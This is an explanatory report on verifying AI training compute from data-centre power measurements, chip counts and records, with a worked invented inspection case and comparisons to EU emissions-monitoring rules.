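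Software can also change how a chip does a calculation. On Nvidia's GB200, *Exceeding the Numerical and Performance Characteristics of IEEE-754 SGEMM* (2026) found that building a 32-bit product out of 16-bit ones was about 40% more power-efficient than calculating it directly. Users can turn this on with a single setting, so an inspector who knew the chip and the task could still misestimate the energy used.

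### Estimates for ordinary training runs

The uncertainty is much smaller if the checker knows what kind of work the chip was doing. The LessWrong post *flop around and find out llm training workload size* describes a test on two older Nvidia V100 GPUs, using 88 small jobs that imitated language-model training. All the jobs used 16-bit arithmetic and kept the GPUs at least 80% busy. A formula was calibrated on two-thirds of the jobs and then used to estimate the number of operations in the rest from their power readings. This was repeated with 200 random splits.

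The median error was 12.9%. Adding data on memory use and traffic between the GPUs to the formula raised the error to 15.1%, but a small neural network that used all the signals had an error of 10.4%. An earlier test on a small hobbyist computer, described in *Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the NVIDIA Jetson Orin Nano*, had a mean error of 4.5%.

A 13% error would be well within the 30% margin that the European guidelines allow for reported computation. But the author calibrated the formula on the same two GPUs, using similar jobs with known operation counts. A regulator would need comparable calibration runs for each type of hardware, and half of its estimates could be off by more than the median error. Deliberate concealment weakens these checks, whether they estimate the amount of computation or identify training.

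### The most computation a power record leaves open

Kimpson and colleagues therefore looked for a worst case. Suppose a developer declares some computation and an inspector knows the chip's total energy use. They define β as the largest amount of undeclared computation that would still be consistent with that energy, as a share of what the machine could have done in the same period in the declared number format. In simplified notation, their bound is:

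$$\beta = \min\left[\frac{h\,(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}}) + \Delta P_0 / F}{r_{\text{min}}},\ (1-h)\,\gamma\right]$$

- $h$ is the share of the machine's capacity that the declared work took.
- $r_{\text{high}}$ and $r_{\text{low}}$ are the most and least energy per operation that the declared work might have needed.
- $\Delta P_0$ is the uncertainty in the power that the chip draws for reasons other than computing.
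- $F$ is the chip's peak speed in the declared format.
- $r_{\text{min}}$ is the least energy that an additional operation could need.
- $\gamma$ is the peak speed of undeclared operations relative to declared ones.

The expression on the left limits other work by energy. The inspector doesn't know exactly how much energy the declared work needed, and the unexplained remainder could have powered other operations. The expression on the right limits other work by time, because that work had to fit into the capacity that the declared work left free.

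For declared work in 16-bit arithmetic on an A100, the energy range is 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules, $r_{\text{min}}$ is 0.51 picojoules and $\Delta P_0$ is 41.2 watts. The chip's peak speed is 312 trillion operations per second, and $\gamma$ is 2 because the A100 can run 8-bit operations twice as fast. The two limits meet when the declared work takes 42% of capacity:

$$\frac{0.42 \times 1.09 + 0.13}{0.51} \approx (1 - 0.42) \times 2 \approx 1.16$$

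In the worst case, the inspector could not rule out undeclared work equal to 116% of everything the machine could have done in its declared format. This figure assumes a perfect meter and an inspector who has confirmed both the number format and that the declared work ran.

The bound may be too pessimistic, because it combines the least favourable value of every quantity, and a real chip might not reach them all at once. In tests with closely matched energy totals, Kimpson and colleagues found that computation differed by up to 0.41 of capacity. The true worst case is therefore between 0.41 and the bound of 1.16, a range too wide to infer much about computation from total energy without other evidence.

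### What would narrow the bound

More information about the machine and its work reduces β. Each row of the table adds information to the rows above it. The last column applies the bound to 10,000 A100s running for 90 days, assuming that the bound for one chip also holds for a whole site.

| What the inspector knows or assumes | β | Operations left open at the site |
|---|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 1.16 | 2.8 × 10^25 |
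| The chip's clock speed, and where in memory its data came from | No figure | – |
| The energy that the declared work needs, from running it again | 0.34 | 8.2 × 10^24 |
| Any undeclared work needs at least as much energy as a tested language model | 0.071 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| The chip was in use throughout | 0.059 | 1.4 × 10^24 |

The range in the last column runs from nearly three times the AI Act's threshold of 10^25 operations to about a seventh of it.

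Clock speed matters because a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, and energy per operation rises with the square of the voltage. Kimpson and colleagues give no figure for this step, partly because the computing service they used did not let them set the clock speed. They also know of no method an inspector could use today to observe it reliably.

An inspector who reruns the declared work on similar hardware can measure its energy directly instead of allowing for the full range of possible values. Kimpson and colleagues assume that this measurement would be within 0.05 picojoules per operation of the developer's chip, which gives a β of about 0.34. For hardware from different makers, they use a gap of 0.2 picojoules, which raises β to about 0.54. If the clock speed is unknown, β stays near 1 because the developer's chip may have run at a different voltage.

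The drop to 0.071 comes from assuming that the undeclared work is useful computation. The first bound used 0.51 picojoules per operation, the energy needed to multiply zeros, which produces nothing useful. When Kimpson and colleagues ran part of Pythia-6.9B, an openly released language model, on real text in mostly 8-bit arithmetic, each additional operation used at least 2.53 picojoules, about five times as much. They don't claim that all useful computation uses this much energy, so a more efficient model could raise β again.

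The final step concerns the power the chip draws without computing, which in an idle A100 ranged from 62.9 watts when cold to 96.2 watts just after heavy work. If the inspector knows that the chip was in use throughout, they can exclude the cold readings, which reduces the uncertainty. Measuring idle power directly would reduce β to 0.030.

All the figures from 0.34 down depend on observing the clock speed, which nobody can yet do from outside. For now, the realistic value is close to 1, and 0.059 is an estimate of what better instruments might achieve if some favourable assumptions hold.

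Assuming that any undeclared work also used 16-bit arithmetic would lower the 1.16 to 0.66. Kimpson and colleagues consider this reasonable for training a frontier model. The assumption is less safe on newer chips, which support 8-bit and 4-bit floating-point formats.

### From one chip to a whole site

Measurements vary little between chips of the same model. When Kimpson and colleagues repeated theirs on three more A100s, the results agreed to within 2% or 3%. If such differences are random, they mostly cancel out in a large total. For 10,000 chips that differ by 3%, the average would typically be off by 0.03%.

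Errors in assumptions about the workload don't shrink as the number of chips grows, because the chips in a training run all do much the same thing. If a checker assumes 1.6 picojoules per operation but the run uses 2.0, the estimated number of operations will be 25% too high, whether the site has ten chips or 100,000.

This affects national estimates less, because some operators' servers draw more than the average that LBNL assumes and others draw less. If the errors at 400 equal-sized sites were independent and typically 30%, the error in their combined total would typically be 1.5%. In practice the errors are partly shared, as with LBNL's assumption about inference utilization, so they cancel less completely. Someone checking a single site would still face a typical error of 30%.

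Kimpson and colleagues did not calculate β for a whole facility. Its value would depend on how the operator spread the declared work among the chips, and cooling and power conversion would add further uncertainty.

### The rhythm of a large training run

Identifying the kind of work may be easier, because a large training run repeats a short cycle. The chips compute briefly, then exchange results and wait for one another, drawing less power while they wait. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) includes recordings of real loads in which the power draw of thousands of GPUs rises and falls together.

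Chips in a training run work in step, so the rhythm of their power use is visible in a building's total power draw. If 10,000 chips each vary by 100 watts in step, the total varies by 1 MW, whereas independent changes would mostly cancel and the total would typically vary by about 10 kW. Inference servers answer different requests at different times, so their combined load should have no steady rhythm.

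Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter outside the operator's control could detect a large training run. They simulated five-minute power recordings of data centres running either a large training run or inference, with several small training jobs in the background. The training cycle repeated between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second. Their program split each recording into 16-second pieces, measured the strength of each frequency, and looked for a strong frequency that changed only slowly from piece to piece.

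The program detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs when the alarm level was set to give false alarms on 1% of recordings without the large run. This held even when the rhythm drifted, as it does in practice when a slow or overheated component delays the other chips. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs with a steady rhythm but only 23% when the rhythm drifted moderately.

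### How fast the meter has to be

The result depends heavily on the meter's speed. To record a rhythm properly, a meter must take at least two readings per cycle, and each reading must cover no more than a small part of the cycle.

| Readings per second | Averaging time of each reading | Training runs detected |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | None | Nearly all |
| 2 | None | Nearly all |
| 1 | None | 33% |
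| 20 | 0.5 seconds | 94% |
| 20 | 1 second | 32% |

Averaging power over a full second removes most of the rhythm because the high and low parts of the cycle cancel. Two readings per second are enough only if the meter doesn't filter out fast changes before each reading. Kimpson and colleagues estimate that a meter with such a filter would need about 3.4 readings per second.

Ordinary billing data are far too coarse to show individual power cycles. At one cycle per second, a 15-minute reading averages 900 cycles and a monthly bill about 2.6 million, while an annual energy report gives a single number. A developer could therefore publish accurate energy figures for years without showing when its site was training and when it was answering requests.

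More frequent readings would not require much storage. Two readings per second for 100 days come to about 17 million numbers, which fit easily on a laptop. Installing a suitable meter and giving the regulator access to its data would be harder.

Some utilities may soon need fast meters anyway. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (2026) reports that the American utility Southern Company limits rapid swings in a data centre's load to 10 MW if they repeat 0.1 to 5 times a second, and to 2.5 MW if they repeat faster, up to 55 times a second. Enforcing the whole rule would take more than 100 readings per second, far more than the program needs. But complying with it may weaken the rhythm in a site's power draw, which would make training harder to recognise.

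### False alarms and untested assumptions

At a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period, a site with no large training run would set off about three alarms a day, because a day has 288 such periods. When Kimpson and colleagues instead combined the evidence from many periods, only three of 2,000 simulated days without a large run produced an alarm.

Periodic activity other than training can also set off the alarm: a repeating scientific calculation, a regular pattern of inference requests and the cycling of a power controller each did so in at least 97% of simulated recordings. An alarm is therefore a reason to ask for job logs or inspect the site, but it is weak evidence of a violation without logs or an inspection. A site might also be allowed to run small training jobs, and inspectors cannot tell from the rhythm of the power readings alone how much computation a run used.

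The larger weakness is that nobody has tried the program on a real facility's power readings. The simulations use a model of training from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which is based on published measurements. Kimpson and colleagues had to create their own model of inference and have not checked it against recordings. If real inference has a steadier rhythm than in their model, the false-alarm rate will be higher than in the simulations.

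Power cycles in real training may also be slower. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) reports measured power swings that repeat anywhere from once a second to once every few tens of seconds. The program searched for cycles lasting about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, so it could miss some honest runs entirely. To find slower cycles, it would have to analyse longer stretches of the recording.

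### Sensors on individual chips

Measurements on real hardware exist mainly for single chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current 10 million times a second. From five-second recordings, their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for AI models not used to develop it. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power draw when the chip updated the model's parameters.

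These results don't confirm that the method would work with a building's meter. A single chip doesn't wait for other chips, so it lacks most of the regular variation in power that the meter would need to detect. On one A100, Kimpson and colleagues found that the training cycle changed the power by only about 0.4%.

A checker can also compare a chip's supply current with recordings of the work that its operator declared. Kimpson (2026) tested this in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, using 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200. A program trained only on recordings of inference and idling flagged anything that looked different. It flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained training, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

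That performance depended on complete recordings. When Kimpson left out recordings of the idle chip, the program's alarm was on almost the whole time the chip was idle. A different gap made the program miss all the training without raising any false alarms, so it appeared to be working normally. An inspector can catch that fault by running a known training job and checking whether it sets off the alarm.

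Built-in sensors would avoid the need for a probe on every chip. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine standard readings from Nvidia GPUs, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. According to Kimpson, this method identified training with 98% accuracy across nine types of GPU. Sampling once a second is probably enough here because the readings other than power add information that a power meter lacks. But all nine readings pass through software that the operator controls.

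## Checking one reported figure against hardware and meters

An inspector can combine a power reading with a hardware count and the developer's records to see how much of a site's energy use the developer has explained. The power reading alone is not enough to determine how much computation the site performed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar exercise, which it calls compute accounting, in which the inspector estimates a site's total computation and checks that declared work accounts for nearly all of it.

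### The procedure

An energy version has seven steps.

1. Fix the boundary and the dates. The developer states which buildings, equipment and activities its figure covers, and when the run started and ended.
2. Count the chips in those buildings, and note their model and the number in each server.
3. Calculate a range for the energy that this hardware would probably have used between those dates.
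4. Read the meters for the same dates, including any on generators.
5. Subtract cooling and power losses, the idle power of servers that were not working, and any other jobs that the developer has declared.
6. Compare the result with the reported energy of the run.
7. Examine the residual, the metered energy that no declared use explains.

The inspector should calculate the range before seeing the meter reading. Otherwise it is too easy to choose the utilization that makes the two match.

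### An invented case

As an invented example, suppose a developer has 50,000 H100 GPUs in 6,250 servers at one site. It reports that a training run there lasted 90 days and used 60 GWh of IT energy. The site has no generators, and its grid meter recorded 110 GWh over the same 90 days.

The inspector first estimates energy use from the hardware. At the 80% utilization that Smith and colleagues assume for training, each server averages 6.6 kW, so the servers would use 89 GWh in 90 days. With a PUE of 1.145, that is about 102 GWh at the meter. A utilization of 75% to 85% gives 98 to 107 GWh.

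The meter reading of 110 GWh is slightly above that range, but the calculation leaves out the switches that connect the servers. Epoch AI's ratio of 1.14 for other IT equipment would raise the 102 GWh to about 116 GWh. The count and the meter therefore agree fairly well, and nothing suggests that the site has hidden servers. The reported 60 GWh is much harder to reconcile with the meter.

| | Energy |
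|---|---|
| Metered total | 110 GWh |
| Cooling and power losses, at a PUE of 1.145 | 14 GWh |
| IT energy | 96 GWh |
| Reported training run | 60 GWh |
| Unexplained IT energy | 36 GWh |

To see why 36 GWh matters, the inspector can convert it into operations. The measurements by Newkirk and colleagues imply that a busy H100 uses about 0.97 kW, including its share of the server. At that power, 36 GWh would run the GPUs for 37 million GPU-hours. If they reached 40% of their peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, they would perform

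$$37 \times 10^6 \times 3600 \times 0.4 \times 989 \times 10^{12} \approx 5 \times 10^{25} \text{ operations}$$

This is five times the AI Act's threshold. In 8-bit arithmetic, the same energy might be enough for up to 10^26 operations.

Under the same 16-bit assumptions, the reported 60 GWh corresponds to 8.8 × 10^25 operations. If the unexplained energy also went into training the same model, the total would be about 1.4 × 10^26 operations. The developer would then have exceeded a limit of 10^26 operations by about 40% while appearing to be below it.

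Idle servers could have used some of the 36 GWh. At 0.97 kW per GPU, the reported run accounts for 62 million of the 108 million GPU-hours available in 90 days. If the GPUs had idled for the other 46 million, their servers would have used about 12 GWh, leaving 24 GWh.

The inspector should divide that 24 GWh by the extra power that a GPU and its share of the server draw when they start working, which is about 0.71 kW. Dividing by 0.97 kW would underestimate the possible computation, because undeclared work would have replaced some of the idle time. Using 0.71 kW gives 34 million GPU-hours, or 4.9 × 10^25 operations, so allowing for idle power hardly changes the estimate.

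### How much depends on PUE

The inspector took the PUE of 1.145 from a national model, and the site's own PUE could easily differ. The table keeps the meter reading at 110 GWh and the reported run at 60 GWh.

| PUE | IT energy | Unexplained | Operations it could power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 100 GWh | 40 GWh | 5.9 × 10^25 |
| 1.145 | 96 GWh | 36 GWh | 5.3 × 10^25 |
| 1.20 | 92 GWh | 32 GWh | 4.6 × 10^25 |
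| 1.45 | 76 GWh | 16 GWh | 2.3 × 10^25 |
| 1.58 | 70 GWh | 10 GWh | 1.4 × 10^25 |

Raising the assumed PUE from 1.10 to 1.20 reduces the calculated IT energy by about 8 GWh, which is enough for 1.2 × 10^25 operations. An error of 0.1 in PUE could therefore hide a training run large enough to cross the EU threshold, or make an honest developer appear to have carried one out. Such an error is quite possible even if the operator's published PUE is accurate, because that figure is normally an annual average and a 90-day run might take place in summer.

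In this case, though, PUE cannot explain the whole residual. It would have to be 1.83 to do so, far higher than expected for a modern AI facility. Even at 1.58, the industry average for 2023, 10 GWh would remain unexplained.

A meter on the IT equipment would remove most of this uncertainty. If it were placed at the output of the backup power system, its reading would still include wiring losses. At 2%, these losses would be about 1.9 GWh, equivalent to 2.8 × 10^24 operations. That is over a quarter of the EU threshold, but much less than the error from guessing the PUE.

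Baker and colleagues point out that every extra piece of equipment behind a meter adds error, because the inspector has to estimate its energy use and subtract it. But metering each chip precisely might require redesigned servers, while a few standard meters can cover a whole site. They suggest one sensor per rack as a cheaper option for inspectors who can accept larger errors.

A training run is also harder to detect at a larger site. A run of 10^25 operations would use about 6.8 GWh of IT energy, or 7% of the total in the invented case. At a site with ten times as many GPUs, the same run would be only 0.7% of the total, which is close to the error of the utility's meter, so even a very good reconciliation could miss it.

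### Which mismatches are innocent

A residual of 36 GWh does not show that the developer did anything wrong. The table gives some ordinary explanations, which overlap and so cannot simply be added.

| Possible explanation | How much of the 36 GWh it could cover | Records that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The 60 GWh covers only the GPUs | All | GPU-hours of the run, rack meters |
| The servers also did inference or experiments | All | Job logs, customer invoices |
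| The developer calculated energy from an operation count that omits repeated calculations | Up to 20 GWh | Power logs, a rerun of part of the training |
| Some servers sat idle | About 12 GWh | Rack meters |
| The run lasted 80 days instead of 90 | About 11 GWh | Hourly meter readings, job logs |
| The PUE was 1.20 | About 4 GWh | A meter on the IT equipment |

The inspector should check early whether the developer reported only its GPUs' sensor readings. Morrison and colleagues logged about 600 watts per H100 during training. At that power, 60 GWh would be 100 million GPU-hours, and whole servers would use about 97 GWh over the same period, almost exactly the IT energy implied by the meter.

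The inspector can test this explanation against the GPU-hours the developer declared. If the developer declared about 100 million GPU-hours, it probably used the wrong boundary for energy but reported the full length of the run. GPUs running at 40% of peak speed would perform about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in that time, so the developer should have declared about that many. If it declared 62 million GPU-hours and 8.8 × 10^25 operations, the sensor explanation fails, and the inspector still has to account for 36 GWh.

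Inference is a harder explanation to check because it could account for any amount of energy, but financial records can help. At the $2 per GPU-hour that Baker and colleagues assume in one of their cost estimates, 37 million GPU-hours would be worth about $74 million. A developer that sold this much computing should have matching invoices and payments. If it used the chips for its own experiments, it would have no customer invoices, and the inspector would have to rely more on job logs.

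Logs can be false too, so the inspector may need to test whether the declared jobs took place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that operators keep a registry with copies of each model saved during training and everything needed to repeat the work. An inspector could then rerun a sample of the work in a data centre that both sides trust. The registry could be ready in under a year, by the proposal's estimate, but rerunning the work requires access to code that the developer may be very reluctant to share.

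Some mismatches are harder to explain innocently:

- The meter shows more energy than the counted hardware could use. In the invented case, that limit is about 137 GWh, assuming that the servers trained without a break and the other IT equipment added 14%.
- The meter shows less energy than the developer reported. Either the report is wrong, or the site has another source of power, or part of the run took place elsewhere.
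- Racks drew full power when the logs recorded them as idle.
- The working and idle time in the logs adds up to much less than 108 million GPU-hours.
- The developer changes its explanation each time a record contradicts it.

An unmetered gas generator could have supplied another 36 GWh of IT energy without changing the grid reading. To power the cooling as well, it would have burned gas containing roughly 100 to 140 GWh of energy, and that gas should appear in a supplier's accounts. Baker and colleagues also recommend looking for hidden cables and unmetered backup generators, and comparing the metered power with the site's cooling equipment and heat output.

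For ambiguous findings, they suggest first asking for clarification. The inspector could then investigate the particular building or group of employees, ask for more sensitive information, and in extreme cases demand that the developer switch off some or all of its chips. In the invented case, the GPU-hours and rack readings would probably be enough to rule out several of the explanations. A shutdown would be hard to justify based on a 36 GWh residual alone, because a reporting error could account for all of it.

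### When two methods agree for the wrong reason

The hardware count and the meter are supposed to check each other, but they can share inputs. Suppose that the developer did use the missing 36 GWh for undeclared training and wants to hide it. It lets the inspector count the chips and read the grid meter, but supplies three other figures itself:

- an average utilization of 63%
- a PUE of 1.45
- 16 GWh of inference.

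The hardware calculation now gives 76 GWh of IT energy and 110 GWh at the meter, which matches the reading. Starting from the meter, the inspector divides 110 GWh by the PUE of 1.45 to get 76 GWh, then subtracts 16 GWh for inference to get the reported 60 GWh. Both methods agree with the report even though it is false. The PUE is the American average and the utilization is ordinary, so neither would attract much attention.

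In this example, the inflated PUE hides 20 GWh of IT energy as cooling, and the false label hides the other 16 GWh as inference. A single trusted meter on the IT equipment would reveal the 20 GWh, because it would read 96 GWh instead of 76, but it would not reveal the false label.

What matters is therefore who supplied each input, and whether anyone else holds a record that would contradict it if it were false.

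| Input | If the developer supplies it | A more independent source |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Its inventory | The inspector's count, the manufacturer's sales records |
| Total energy | Readings from its own meters | The utility and any fuel supplier |
| PUE | An annual average | The inspector's meter on the IT equipment |
| Utilization | Job logs | Rack meters that the inspector has tested |
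| GPU-hours of the run | Job logs | A cloud company's billing records |
| Purpose of other jobs | A declaration | Customer payments, a rerun of sampled jobs |

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that cloud companies already record which types of chips each customer uses and for how long. Their billing records would be a useful check on a developer that rents its chips, but a developer that owns its data centre may have no such outside record. A cloud company that depends on one developer for much of its income may also not be a very independent source.

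Independence also matters for monitoring programs like Kimpson's, which learn from recordings of permitted work. If an operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the program can miss hidden training later, so an inspector should supervise the recording.

### Proposals that combine power with other evidence

Several recent proposals use power readings alongside chip records and inspections. Most concern treaties between countries, whose governments might try hard to hide a violation.

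*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes collecting several years of sales records from chip manufacturers and distributors, and inventories of existing chips. Satellite and aerial images and unusually high power use would help identify undeclared sites for inspectors to visit. This addresses a weakness of the invented case, in which the inspector examined only the site the developer named. If sales records showed that the developer had bought 70,000 H100s, the inspector would need to find the other 20,000. But these methods mainly locate hardware and would not show what it had computed.

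*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* focuses on that second problem. The operator would have to show that the unverified operations or chip-hours were too few for a violation. Under a limit of 10^25 operations, the developer in the invented case would need to account for about 93% of its IT energy. Under a limit of 10^26, the 36 GWh would be too little for a separate violation in 16-bit arithmetic, but the inspector would still have to consider whether it was used for the declared run or for one spread over several sites.

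Baker and colleagues suggest accounting in chip-hours, using power meters only to establish when the chips were active. The inspector divides the declared operations by the highest speed the chips could plausibly have achieved. Baker and colleagues say training at about 50% of peak speed is already common. At that speed, the declared 8.8 × 10^25 operations would take 49 million GPU-hours.

This assumption prevents a developer from gaining hidden computing time by running its declared work faster than the inspector expects, but it also puts honest developers with inefficient software at a disadvantage. If the declared run had reached only 40% of peak speed, it would have needed 62 million GPU-hours, and the developer would have to account for 12 million GPU-hours lost to inefficiency. Baker and colleagues suggest assuming a speed that is achievable in practice and, if necessary, helping the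 developer reach it.

A more direct approach would be to measure computation on the chips themselves. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would produce signed measurements of the computation in a training run, so there would be no need to convert energy into operations. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, power monitoring and physical inspection are possible now, and chip registries need engineering work but no fundamental research. The paper places on-chip metering of operations much further away, citing an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for widespread use.

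Baker and colleagues acknowledge that many of the technologies they discuss do not exist yet or have not been thoroughly tested, so a regulator would probably have to rely on meters, inspections and records for the next few years. But a national regulator could have an easier task than treaty inspectors if the law let it demand job logs, customer contracts and access to the building. It could also punish a company for falsifying these records.

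### How emissions rules handle the same problem

Regulators of industrial pollution have long had to compare measurements with calculations. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2066* (2018) sets European rules for monitoring greenhouse gas emissions. Its Article 46, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 46 Corroborating with calculation of emissions*, requires operators that measure their emissions to also calculate them for the same sources, with exceptions for nitrous oxide from nitric acid production and carbon dioxide sent for transport or storage.

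The calculation does not have to follow the regulation's accuracy tiers. This makes sense for a cross-check, because even a rough calculation can reveal a large measurement error. An AI energy rule could work the same way, with metered energy as the reported figure and a hardware calculation to support it. Annex XI of the AI Act, by contrast, accepts a calculation alone.

However, Article 46 makes the operator responsible for both the measurement and the calculation, so it does not by itself make the two independent. The European Union's newer methane rules, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1787* (2024), go further. According to *EU Methane Regulation (EUMR) (EU) 2024/1787*, a page from SGS, an inspection company that sells verification services, operators must quantify emissions both from individual sources and for the whole site. They must also submit annual inventories that have passed independent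 verification.

That arrangement is close to what a check on training energy would need. The source-level figures correspond to a count of the servers, and the site-level figure to the facility's meter. But fuel burned is a firmer basis for calculating carbon dioxide than energy is for calculating operations, because the carbon in a tonne of fuel limits how much carbon dioxide it can produce, whereas a gigawatt-hour can power very different numbers of operations. An AI regulator could copy the requirement for two methods and an independent verifier, but it would also need evidence about how the developer used its chips.
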